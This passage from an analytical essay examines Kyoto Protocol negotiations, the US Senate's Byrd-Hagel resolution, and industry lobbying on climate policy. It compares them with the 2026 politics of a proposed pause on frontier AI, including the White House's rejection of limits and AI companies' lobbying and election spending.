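| −6% | Canada, Hungary, Japan, Poland |
| −5% | Croatia |
| 0% | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| +1% | Norway |
| +8% | Australia |
| +10% | Iceland |

Costs influenced some of the targets. Iceland and Norway had few cheap cuts to make because their electricity was clean, and Australia had a growing, coal-based economy. But negotiators do not seem to have set the targets to equalise costs. In the Stanford models, the median loss is almost twice as large for the United States as for Japan, although their targets are one percentage point apart.

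Political difficulty at home does not explain the targets either. In *The Kyoto Protocol: Two-Level Bargaining and European Integration*, McLean and Stone found that governments facing greater domestic obstacles to ratification did not obtain easier limits. They tested political obstacles rather than abatement costs, so their result does not show how much cost estimates influenced the talks.

The choice of base year shifted costs between countries even when the percentage targets stayed the same. Negotiators took 1990 from the 1992 Convention, which had encouraged industrialised countries to return to 1990 emissions by 2000. By 1996 American energy emissions were already about 9 per cent above the 1990 level, so the American target meant a cut of about 14 per cent from 1996. The 1990 base year favoured Russia and Germany, where heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, and Britain, which had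 begun replacing coal with gas. Some formerly communist countries could choose an earlier year, and Poland chose 1988, before its output collapsed.

Accounting rules also softened the American target. In October 1997, President Clinton had proposed returning emissions to 1990 levels. The Clinton White House report calculates that the final target, 7 per cent below 1990 levels, was at most 3 percentage points stricter than his proposal. Countries could use 1995 as the base year for three synthetic gases, which eased the American target by about one percentage point. The protocol also left the carbon absorbed by forests out of the 1990 baseline but counted some of it towards the target, which eased it by about three more.

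Australia gained more from a similar rule. Under Article 3.7 of the protocol, a country whose land use and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 adds its land-clearing emissions to its baseline. Suppose such a country emitted 80 units from fuel and industry in 1990 and 20 from clearing land. A target of 8 per cent above its baseline allows it 108 units. If clearing then falls to 10 units, its other emissions can rise from 80 to 98, more than 22 per cent. Australian land clearing had already fallen sharply by 1997. Delegates accepted the rule at Australia's insistence in the last hours at Kyoto, and it became known as the Australia clause.

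These concessions did not secure early ratification. Harrison and Sundstrom (2007), in *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, found that opposition was strongest in the countries where compliance would cost most, including Australia, despite its lenient target. Australian business and labour both opposed the treaty, and the country did not ratify it until December 2007.

The EU took account of unequal costs most openly, when it divided its target among its own members. The Kyoto Protocol allowed them to meet the EU's 8 per cent cut jointly, and their governments agreed on each country's share in June 1998. Germany and Denmark accepted cuts of 21 per cent, Britain 12.5 per cent and Luxembourg 28 per cent. France, which already relied on nuclear power, only had to hold its emissions steady. Poorer states that expected to grow were allowed to increase their emissions, among them Spain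 (by 15 per cent), Greece (25 per cent) and Portugal (27 per cent).

The EU's division of emissions cuts among its members built on a method from Utrecht University that treated power stations, energy-intensive export industries and the rest of the economy separately, so that a country's fuel mix and exports affected its share. The division did not equalise marginal costs, and the estimated carbon price needed to meet each country's share without emissions trading ranged from $91 a tonne in Britain to $385 in Denmark. But EU governments already had institutions for trading favours on other matters, which a group of rival states would lack.

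### What could be estimated for an AI pause

Economists could use the same four steps to estimate the part of a pause's cost that comes from lost income. They would forecast how much computation developers would use without a limit, subtract the amount allowed under the compute cap, estimate the value of the lost computation and add up the losses. Data on chip prices, investment and AI companies' revenue could help with the first steps.

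The result would depend heavily on the forecast. If new frontier systems would add half a percentage point to national income each year, a two-year halt would leave income about 1 per cent below its forecast level. If they would add three points a year, the loss would be about 6 per cent. Energy modellers could observe how people had responded to past changes in fuel prices, but a cap on training blocks systems that nobody has yet used, so there are no past sales from which to draw a cost curve. The American dispute also suggests that the short-term shock, such as a fall in data-centre investment and share prices, could exceed the lasting loss, and modellers would have to count it separately.

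The security part does not fit this method because it depends on what rivals do. The cost of replacing a coal plant in Ohio changes little if China keeps burning coal. A pause that leaves the United States and China in the same relative position may reduce US security only slightly, but the same pause could reduce it greatly if China secretly continued development. Analysts can estimate a technological lead in months, but those months have no market price. Governments also keep much of the evidence about military uses secret, so other negotiators would find a claimed security loss harder to check than Congress found the White House's estimate.

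## The exemption of developing countries and the US Senate's refusal

The US Senate set two conditions for a climate treaty in July 1997, before the American emissions target was known. The treaty could not seriously harm the American economy, and developing countries had to accept limits too. The American government had already agreed in Berlin two years earlier to exempt developing countries from new limits.

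### From the 1992 Convention to the Berlin Mandate

Under the 1992 Convention's principle of differentiated responsibilities, the 129 parties outside Annex I counted as developing countries. They ranged from the poorest countries to South Korea and Mexico, which had both joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, by the end of 1996. The division between Annex I and the other parties mattered little at first because neither group had binding emissions limits.

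The exemption of developing countries mattered more once voluntary action had failed. Most industrialised countries were not on course to return to their 1990 emissions, and in April 1995 the parties met in Berlin to plan a stricter agreement. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) summarise the resulting Berlin Mandate in *Why the United States did not become a party*. The parties would negotiate numerical limits, industrialised countries would take the first steps, and developing countries would not have to cut or limit their emissions under the new protocol.

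The Clinton administration accepted these terms against the advice of several members of Congress. At a House hearing in March 1995, legislators had asked for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out any major emitter. In July 1996 the administration also called for the industrialised countries' limits to be legally binding. It proposed to discuss limits for developing countries only after the Kyoto conference.

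### The arguments over the exemption

Developing countries argued that the industrialised world had caused the problem and could afford to solve it. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades, so much of the future warming would come from fuel rich countries had already burned. Poor countries also needed more energy to escape poverty, and early limits on emissions might have held back their growth. Tim Wirth, a senior State Department official, made a similar point about current emissions when he told senators that the United States had 4 per cent of the world's people and produced 20 per cent of its carbon emissions.

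Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas replied that the United States also produced more than 26 per cent of the world's goods and services. American emissions per unit of output were below the world average. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the right to emit should be based more on population or on economic output.

Opponents of the exemption pointed to forecasts that developing countries would emit more than the industrialised world by about 2015. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, expected China to burn 42 per cent of the world's coal by then and the United States 16 per cent. On those figures, growth elsewhere would soon cancel out any American cut. Byrd added that building a clean economy from the start is easier than correcting a dirty one later, and that developing countries were at greater risk from a changing climate.

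Another objection was leakage, the movement of industry and its emissions to countries without limits. Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska quoted a draft report for the US Department of Energy on six industries, including steel, aluminium and cement. It concluded that limits on participating countries alone would hardly reduce emissions and would mainly shift output and jobs abroad. If that was right, the exemption made the treaty more expensive for the United States and less effective at reducing emissions. But the finding applied to industries that use a lot of energy and sell goods that are easy to ship. Much of a country's emissions come from power stations, offices and cars, which cannot move abroad.

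The two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Byrd told the Senate that a country's limit should depend on its level of development, and that the first commitment could be modest and tighten later. He did not ask China to accept the American target, and a cap that allowed Chinese emissions to grow more slowly than forecast would have met his demand. The main dispute was whether developing countries had to accept some binding limit at the start or could wait for a later round.

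### The resolution of 25 July 1997

Byrd, a Democrat, and Hagel, a Republican, wrote their objections into a resolution with 65 sponsors, including themselves. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the Senate declared that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would do either of two things:

- commit Annex I countries to new limits, unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period"
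- "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States"

The Senate also asked for a detailed account of any treaty's costs and the laws needed to carry it out. It passed the resolution 95 to 0, with five senators not voting. As a "sense of the Senate" resolution, it had no legal force, so President Clinton could still sign any treaty. But the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 attend. Even with the support of all five senators who had not voted, Clinton would have needed 62 of the other 95 to accept a treaty that broke their own conditions.

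The vote was unanimous, but senators disagreed about the science and about whether they wanted a treaty. According to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel told the Senate that scientists had not established that there was a problem. Byrd thought the evidence was strong enough to justify immediate action. John Kerry of Massachusetts supported a treaty and voted for the resolution as a negotiating tactic, but noted that some of its sponsors wanted no treaty.

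The senators also read the text differently. Kerry understood "the same compliance period" to give a poor country several more years to reach its goal if it was making an honest effort. Trent Lott, the majority leader, expected developing countries to comply with the same regulations at the same time as the United States. Kerry wanted emissions trading in the treaty, but Hagel opposed it in any form. Hagel also feared that a United Nations body would inspect, fine or even close American companies, and asked how limits on fuel would affect the armed forces. Kerry answered that the United States already enforced trade and arms control agreements without giving up its sovereignty.

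The senators had no official cost estimate. Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had just told Congress that the administration's long-promised economic study had failed. They relied instead on estimates from outside the government. Hagel cited a trade union forecast of 1.25 to 1.5 million lost jobs, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of 600,000 a year.

### From Kyoto to Bush's repudiation

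At Kyoto in December 1997, China and the other developing countries refused binding limits. The following month, Byrd told his colleagues that the protocol met neither of the Senate's conditions and had virtually no chance of winning two-thirds of the votes, an assessment Clinton shared, according to the Congressional Record (1998). But Byrd was less definite about the economic condition, because without a proper cost analysis he could say only that serious harm was possible. He also praised the American negotiators for securing emissions trading and credits for projects in developing countries.

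After the protocol was negotiated, the administration tried to meet the condition on developing countries by encouraging several of them, including China, to adopt voluntary targets that would rise or fall with their economies. In November 1998 President Menem of Argentina announced that his country would accept a binding target, and the United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. But no larger emitter followed Argentina, and Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate. A former official told Hovi and colleagues that there was no point in doing so without commitments from key developing countries, because the treaty would have been "shredded".

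George W. Bush opposed Kyoto in his 2000 presidential campaign but promised a law to control carbon dioxide from power stations. In March 2001 he dropped the promise and rejected the treaty. He repeated both of the Senate's conditions, objecting that Kyoto exempted "80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the American economy. He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote as proof of a consensus. His administration also stopped taking part in talks on the protocol, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) recorded. In July 2001 the other parties, led by the European Union, settled the main remaining disputes without the United States.

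Byrd objected to this use of his resolution. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2001), he pointed out that the Senate had never voted on the Kyoto Protocol itself. He described the resolution as advice on what any administration would need to win approval, and criticised Bush for abandoning the negotiations. He wanted Bush to seek a new agreement with binding limits for every large emitter that would start gentle and tighten over time. He rejected a purely voluntary approach because American emissions had risen at least 11 per cent above their 1990 level under such an approach. In 2003 he added that the resolution had been meant to strengthen American negotiators by letting them point to scrutiny from Congress.

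### The two-level game

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a negotiator in this kind of bargaining plays a game at two levels, seeking a deal with foreign governments while also seeking approval from legislators and interest groups at home. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would pass at home. All the countries can ratify an agreement only if it falls within each one's win-set.

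A two-thirds rule shrinks the win-set, the set of agreements that the Senate would ratify. Suppose the largest emissions cuts that 100 senators would each accept are spread evenly from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A cut of 5 per cent would win 51 votes, enough for a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, the largest cut that could pass would be 3.4 per cent, with 67 votes.

This can help American negotiators. If European governments would sign nothing weaker than 3 per cent, the Americans could truthfully say that they could not go above 3.4, and the Europeans would do better to accept 3.4 than to lose the United States. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier noted that being unable to concede can be an advantage in bargaining. However, if the Europeans insisted on 4 per cent, no agreement could pass the Senate, although one could have passed by simple majority. Putnam called it "involuntary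 defection" when a government agrees to a treaty abroad and then fails to get it ratified at home.

In theory, negotiators look ahead and avoid agreements that one of their legislatures will reject. The Senate warned negotiators five months before Kyoto, but they ignored the warning. To find out why, Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 participants and observers (nine from Germany, eight from Norway and nine from the United States). They let each person answer freely, then read out three explanations, each of which drops one assumption of the theory.

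| Explanation | Assumption dropped | Main evidence for it | Main objection | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegations thought the Senate was bluffing | Negotiators know what each legislature will accept | Europeans overrated the president's power and suspected a bargaining trick | A unanimous vote was hard to mistake for a bluff | considerable |
| Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it | Governments judge a treaty only on its merits | German delegates feared anger at home over a weak treaty | Europeans made large concessions to keep the United States in | least |
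| Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had given up on the Senate and wanted to look climate-friendly | Negotiators have no aims of their own | The administration did little to win senators over | Both men cared about the climate and kept seeking a treaty that could pass | most, but also the most disputed |

Interviewees who thought the administration had given up pointed to Gore's visit to Kyoto. The American delegation had held out for a target equal to its 1990 emissions until Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. It then accepted a 7 per cent cut. One American said that ratification needed champions in the Senate and pressure from industries and states, and that the administration had no strategy for getting either. Others replied that Clinton had set up a White House task force to build support at home, and that he signed because he thought it was right.

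The interviews took place in 2007 and 2008, about ten years after Kyoto, when the outcome was known. Five of the nine Americans had worked in the Clinton White House or State Department and had reason to defend their record. Hovi and colleagues judged the balance of opinion without publishing a count. The favoured explanation also leaves unclear why an administration that wanted to blame the Republicans did not send them the treaty and let them reject it. A weaker version is more plausible, in which Clinton and Gore wanted a treaty, knew that this one could not pass, and signed it in the hope that developing countries would join later. That version also fits their efforts to bring in Argentina.

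### Cost, fairness or party

A vote of 95 to 0 cannot show divisions between parties or regions. The list of sponsors is more informative because 35 senators did not add their names.

| Senators in July 1997 | Number | Sponsors of the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55 | 45 |
| Democrats | 45 | 20 |
| West Virginia, Kentucky and Wyoming | 6 | 6 |
| New England | 12 | 1 |
| New England Republicans | 6 | 1 |

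Republicans were almost twice as likely as Democrats to sponsor the resolution, but region mattered more than party at both extremes. All six senators from the three coal states, three from each party, sponsored it. In New England, which mined no coal and had less heavy industry, only one Republican in six did. Hovi and colleagues also report that opposition came mainly from states that depended on coal, oil, manufacturing or farming. Expected cost therefore helps explain who pushed for the resolution, although sponsorship is only a rough measure of conviction and some senators may have had other reasons.

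Cost explains the unanimous vote less well. Kerry, whose state had less to lose, voted for the resolution because he thought a treaty without China and India would be unfair to Americans and would not work. Senators who worried about jobs, fairness or the climate could all support the condition on developing countries, as could senators who wanted no treaty. That condition was also separate from the economic one, so even a cheap treaty would have failed if it exempted China.

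The vote can't show which of these motives was strongest. That would have required a vote on a treaty that limited China's and India's emissions but was still expensive for the United States, or on a cheap one that exempted them, and the Senate never voted on either. The demand for wider participation was convenient for some senators but sincere for Byrd, who was still asking for a binding treaty in 2001. A senator who had worked with him on the resolution replied a week later, in a speech published by govinfo, the US government's document service, that Kyoto could not work because it left out 134 nations.

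### What Washington said about AI limits in 2026

A treaty limiting frontier AI would face the same two-thirds rule, so 34 senators could block it. Congress might also have to pass laws to enforce it, and most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A domestic law such as Amodei proposes would avoid the two-thirds vote, but it would bind American companies and not Chinese ones. A treaty with that imbalance would have broken the Byrd-Hagel condition on other countries' commitments.

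Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would meet that condition, since China would accept the same limits on the same day. It would less easily meet the condition on economic harm. Hagel's fear of foreign inspectors would be much more justified, because under the draft a Chinese official could refuse an American company permission to train a model.

President Trump rejected limits before any such text was negotiated. On 14 September 2026, two days after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply that whoever wins with AI wins. He also said that the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected AI regulation and drew a parallel with climate change (Kovac,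 *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026).

Trump's clearest statement came on 26 September, after a summit in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He likened warnings about AI to global warming, which he has called a hoax. He said of cooperation with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Xi had urged safeguards at the summit, and the two leaders did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 2 October, Trump was still turning down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

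The administration chose voluntary rules for American companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely, and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". Byrd's objection to voluntary climate programmes would apply to the accord too, though it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their word.

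Some members of Congress disagreed with the president. In September, lawmakers joined company heads in saying that AI development should slow down. It is not known how many senators would accept a treaty, or whether they would insist on China's participation as firmly as the Senate did in 1997.

Trump's position resembles Byrd-Hagel in some respects. In both cases, American politicians feared that limits would give China an advantage, and some of them doubted the danger the limits were meant to prevent. But the Senate in 1997 set a condition that other countries could meet. If China had accepted a limit on its emissions, one of the two objections to Kyoto would have disappeared. Trump has refused to slow American AI and has also declined to work with China, so a Chinese offer to accept equal limits would not by itself change his answer.

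A Chinese limit on emissions would have reduced the harm to American industry, because fewer factories would have had a reason to move abroad, but a Chinese limit on AI would not necessarily protect the American lead. A cap below what both countries have already built, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would remove much of that lead.

In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) attributes a more conditional position to American policymakers. They reportedly want to extend the US lead over China, which Mahmood puts at six to twelve months, to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China would settle for fear of worse terms later. Mahmood names none of these policymakers, and Trump's public remarks contain no such offer. Mahmood also argues that no leading state has ever given up its advantage in a strategic technology by agreement with a weaker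 one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial exception, because Britain, long the strongest naval power, accepted equality with the United States. But American shipyards were about to overtake Britain's, whereas the United States does not expect China to overtake it in AI.

The obstacle has also moved from ratification to negotiation, the other level of Putnam's two-level game. In 1997 the president wanted a treaty that the Senate would not ratify. In 2026 some legislators and several companies that would be restricted asked for a slowdown, and the president refused. Senators can pass a resolution urging him to negotiate, but under the Constitution only the president can conclude a treaty for them to vote on.

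## Industry lobbying and national positions

Harrison and Sundstrom average the Stanford models and estimate that Kyoto would have cost Americans about $200 each per year if industrialised countries could trade emission rights. Few voters would oppose a treaty over that sum, but a small national cost can still decide a country's position if a few companies and regions bear most of it.

Suppose an emissions limit costs a country of 100 million people $10 billion a year and prevents $15 billion in damage. If 20 companies bear the whole cost equally, each loses $500 million, while each citizen gains $150. A single company could spend $50 million campaigning against the limit and still come out far ahead if the campaign worked. A citizen who gives $50 to support the limit makes no noticeable difference, and will benefit anyway if it passes. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in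 1965. It is the same free-rider problem that climate treaties face, but within one country, and it could defeat a limit that would leave the country $5 billion better off.

Fossil fuel producers can avoid the cost of climate policy by passing it on to their customers or by lobbying to prevent the policy altogether, according to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper.

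### The Global Climate Coalition

*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) uses tax returns, testimony to Congress, press reports and interviews to reconstruct the history of the Global Climate Coalition, the first and largest American coalition against limits on emissions. The National Association of Manufacturers founded it in June 1989 with 16 member organisations, and two years later it had 79. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 per cent of its members on average. Oil and gas made up only 15 per cent, although the American Petroleum Institute represented all the large oil companies from the start.

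By 1990 the coalition was arguing in Congress that the science was uncertain, that cuts would harm the economy, and that developing countries had to take part. The last two arguments became the Senate's conditions in 1997. The first became harder to defend in December 1995, when the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists told it that nearly all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. It kept disputing the science in public, but its campaign against Kyoto relied mainly on cost. One economist who worked on its studies later said they had deliberately not examined the full cost of failing to act.

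In 1997 the coalition's head met members of Congress every week, and the coalition helped Byrd and Hagel gather support for their resolution. In September it joined several trade associations in a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The campaign cost more than the $8.3 million the coalition itself recorded spending from 1994 to 2001. It began two months after the Senate voted on the resolution, so it cannot have caused that vote. When organisers tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most member companies saw no need, because they expected the Senate to block the treaty anyway.

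BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners. The coalition became an association of trade bodies in 2000 and announced in January 2002 that it was disbanding.

Officials preparing for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition wrote that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". This is direct evidence of influence, but officials have reason to flatter their guests, and Bush had opposed the treaty since his campaign. Brulle notes that other coalitions and think tanks worked toward the same result and that many of the coalition's records remain unavailable.

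### How much industry spent

Better figures are available for 2000 to 2016. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched the reports that American lobbyists must file for terms such as "greenhouse" and "cap and trade". He found 64,162 reports and used each sector's share of them to estimate its spending on climate. The estimated total was more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million. Business associations and the industries that produce or burn fossil fuels together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

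Lobbying spending rose and fell with the chances of legislation. It stayed below $50 million a year until 2006, then peaked at $362 million in 2009. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency that year, and the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions. Spending fell after Republicans won the House in 2010. Low spending may therefore mean that an industry feels safe, as the coalition's members did in 1998.

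These figures include spending by both sides. Utilities with many gas-fired power stations lobbied for the Waxman-Markey bill, and those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Companies with very high or very low emissions lobbied heavily, while those in between, with less at stake, spent little.

### Which industries object

In *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, Genovese (2019) tested whether the industries that emit most also object most to climate agreements, using 73 statements that business associations submitted to the UN climate talks between 2007 and 2014. Businesses almost never say openly that they oppose a climate agreement, so Genovese treated vagueness as a sign of weak support. A computer model sorted the statements' vocabulary into groups of words that tend to occur together, including one of general terms such as "carbon" and "nation" and another of more concrete terms such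 as "market", "risk" and "cost".

A sector's share of national emissions had almost no effect by itself on how vague statements were, but statements became vaguer when high emissions coincided with heavy involvement in foreign trade. A power company that sells only at home can add the cost of carbon to its customers' bills, while an aluminium exporter that raises its prices may lose buyers to a rival in a country without emissions limits. A low-emission exporter may gain customers from an agreement.

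Genovese found a similar pattern among governments, using the official reports of 115 countries to identify their positions on 43 issues. In farming, mining and manufacturing, countries with more trade in a sector tended to be more cooperative if the sector's emissions were low and less cooperative if they were high. The relationship reversed when the sector produced about 20 per cent of national emissions, and exports mattered more than imports. Denmark, which exports wind turbines, scored about half a point higher than Iceland, which exports aluminium, on a cooperation scale running from roughly −1.75 to 1.75.

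The business sample is narrow, since 68 of the 73 statements came from associations based in the OECD. Vague wording is also an indirect measure of opposition. The study measures industries' interests, not their lobbying, and a government might protect a large export industry for its jobs and tax revenue even if nobody lobbied for it.

Unions and employers can have the same interests. In *Carbon Captured*, Mildenberger calls this "double representation": industrial unions that fear job losses represent carbon polluters on the left, and business associations that fear higher costs represent them on the right. A change of government removes only one of these channels. This helps explain why a Democrat from a coal state and a Republican wrote the Senate's resolution together, and why one of them quoted a union's forecast of job losses.

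Double representation still allows climate policy but influences who pays for it. Norway introduced a carbon tax early but shielded its politically connected industries from the cost. In Australia, the Labor and Green parties passed an emissions trading scheme, which a conservative government later repealed. Mildenberger argues that such differences depend on how industrial interests combine with each country's political institutions.

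### Canada, the United States and Australia

Kyoto would have been expensive for all three countries, and business opposed it strongly in each. Only Canada ratified it on schedule. The table uses Harrison and Sundstrom's figures, with emissions excluding forests and land use.

| | Canada | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut needed below forecast emissions for 2010 | 29% | 31% | 14–29% |
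| Emissions per person in 2004 (tonnes) | 23.3 | 24.1 | 26.4 |
| Growth in emissions, 1990–2004 | 27% | 16% | 26% |
| Who could block ratification | the prime minister | the president, or 34 senators | the government |
| Decision | ratified in 2002 | refused in 2001 | refused in 2002, ratified in 2007 |

The range for Australia depends on how much credit it received for clearing less land. Japan expected to need a cut of about 12 per cent and the European Union one of 3 to 9 per cent, and business there was more divided.

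In the United States, Canada and Australia, cost explains the opposition to the Kyoto Protocol better than it explains the governments' decisions. After Bush rejected the treaty, Canadian companies warned that they would lose business to American competitors, and most provincial governments and some cabinet members also objected. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ratified it anyway. He took the danger of climate change seriously, wanted to leave a legacy before he retired, and faced no legislature that could block him as the Senate could block Clinton. Concentrated power can protect a leader from lobbies, but the leader may also agree with them. Australia's government was similarly free to decide, and it refused to ratify.

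Canadian industry had more success after ratification. The provinces own the oil and gas and could obstruct national policy, and no Canadian government up to 2007 imposed binding limits on companies' emissions. Chrétien's successor, Paul Martin, planned to meet the target mainly through subsidies and credits bought abroad. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office after the 2006 election and soon announced that Canada would not comply. At the time, emissions in 2010 were expected to be at least 50 per cent above the target. Chrétien's decision was enough to ratify the treaty, but it did not oblige his successors to carry it out.

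### Companies that supported limits

Some polluters backed ratification of the treaty, including the oil companies BP, Shell and OMV in Europe. In the United States, large companies formed the US Climate Action Partnership to support legislation on emissions. Genovese notes that companies in high-emission industries also repeatedly asked President Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement. Staying in required little of them because pledges under the agreement are not binding.

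Some of this support may have been a hedge. Brulle's 2018 study reports political scientist Jacob Grumbach's argument that several companies belonged to both the partnership and a coalition fighting the same legislation because they preferred no law but wanted to help write one if it was coming. When a law no longer seemed likely, the partnership's members stopped lobbying for one. This explanation fits the companies in both groups better than it fits the gas-burning utilities, which stood to profit from limits on coal.

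The effect of lobbying is also hard to measure. A senator from a coal state may vote against a treaty because a lobbyist asked or because constituents mine coal, and the vote alone doesn't reveal which. A survey of 98 policy disputes, cited by Brulle, found that the amount each side spent had few consistent effects, while defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to isolate the effect of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill. They estimated how much the bill would raise or lower the value of listed companies and compared this with the companies' lobbying spending. Expected winners outspent expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports their estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of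 becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the resulting expected cost to society at $60 billion.

One explanation, from Olson's theory, is that losers organise better. But Meng and Rode told Carbon Brief that the losers might also have had better information or more scope to lobby on related issues, and that they could not tell from their data which mattered most (Carbon Brief's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Their result supports the view that lobbying has an effect of its own, though it comes from one bill and depends on a model of what would have happened without lobbying.

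### The AI industry's money

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly double its earlier figure, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as before. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone outspent the chip maker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

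These sums are still small compared with climate lobbying at its peak. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying from January to March 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). At that pace they would spend $80 million a year on all subjects, less than a quarter of what companies and campaigners spent on climate alone in 2009. But the timing is similar, since AI companies' spending rose sharply in the third quarter, when they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of new rules (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

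The industry put far more money into elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which compares their methods with the oil industry's. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state rules on AI and punish legislators who promoted them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

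The two largest AI super PAC networks were Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI, and Public First, which supports regulation. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against their main target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept).

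The super PACs changed tactics after a backlash among voters of both parties (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it still had $34 million in hand. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had an interest in saying so, and Bores's defeat may still discourage other legislators. These contests were mainly about domestic rules, so they reveal little about how the industry would fight a treaty.

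### Two readings of the call for a slowdown

The Global Climate Coalition never asked for limits on its own members, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026.

One reading is that the AI company leaders are sincerely worried. They know the technology well, and a slowdown would delay products their companies depend on. Many of their employees had already asked for the means to slow down, and Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators before any law required it.

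The other reading is David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture", that the leading companies want rules that will hold back their rivals. This is most plausible for compulsory tests and resident evaluators, whose fixed costs weigh more on a small company. It is less plausible for a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor, because that rule would bind the leaders first and give their competitors time to catch up. A limit on the pace of the whole industry, however, could keep the current leaders ahead.

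A company may honestly fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that costs it least. The example of the US Climate Action Partnership suggests watching whether companies still ask for binding rules once the threat of legislation fades. OpenAI already resembles the companies that joined both sides of the climate dispute. Its chief executive endorsed the call in September, while a super PAC funded largely by one of its executives and its investors was still spending in October, though those donors may simply disagree with him.

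Several heads of the leading laboratories had asked for a slowdown two days before the US government refused one, so lobbying by those laboratories cannot explain the refusal. President Trump may have listened to investors and other companies, or he may have refused in order to stay ahead of China, regardless of what any company said.

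## Negotiating groups and the oil exporters' claims for compensation

Governments at the UN climate talks usually negotiate in groups, partly to save time. If 195 countries each spoke for three minutes on one agenda item, the statements would take nearly ten hours. Groups also let small delegations share the work, and their members are harder to ignore. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, partly because oil exporters opposed majority votes in the 1990s, so they decide by consensus. In Cancún in 2010 the chair declared a consensus over the objection of Bolivia alone, but few chairs would try that against a large group.

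Countries use the UN's five regional groups mainly to elect officers, as UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* explains. The Asian group includes both Saudi Arabia and the Pacific island nation of Tuvalu, so it would struggle to present a common view on oil. Countries therefore form other groups to negotiate, and many belong to several.

| Group | Members | Shared position | Where costs diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
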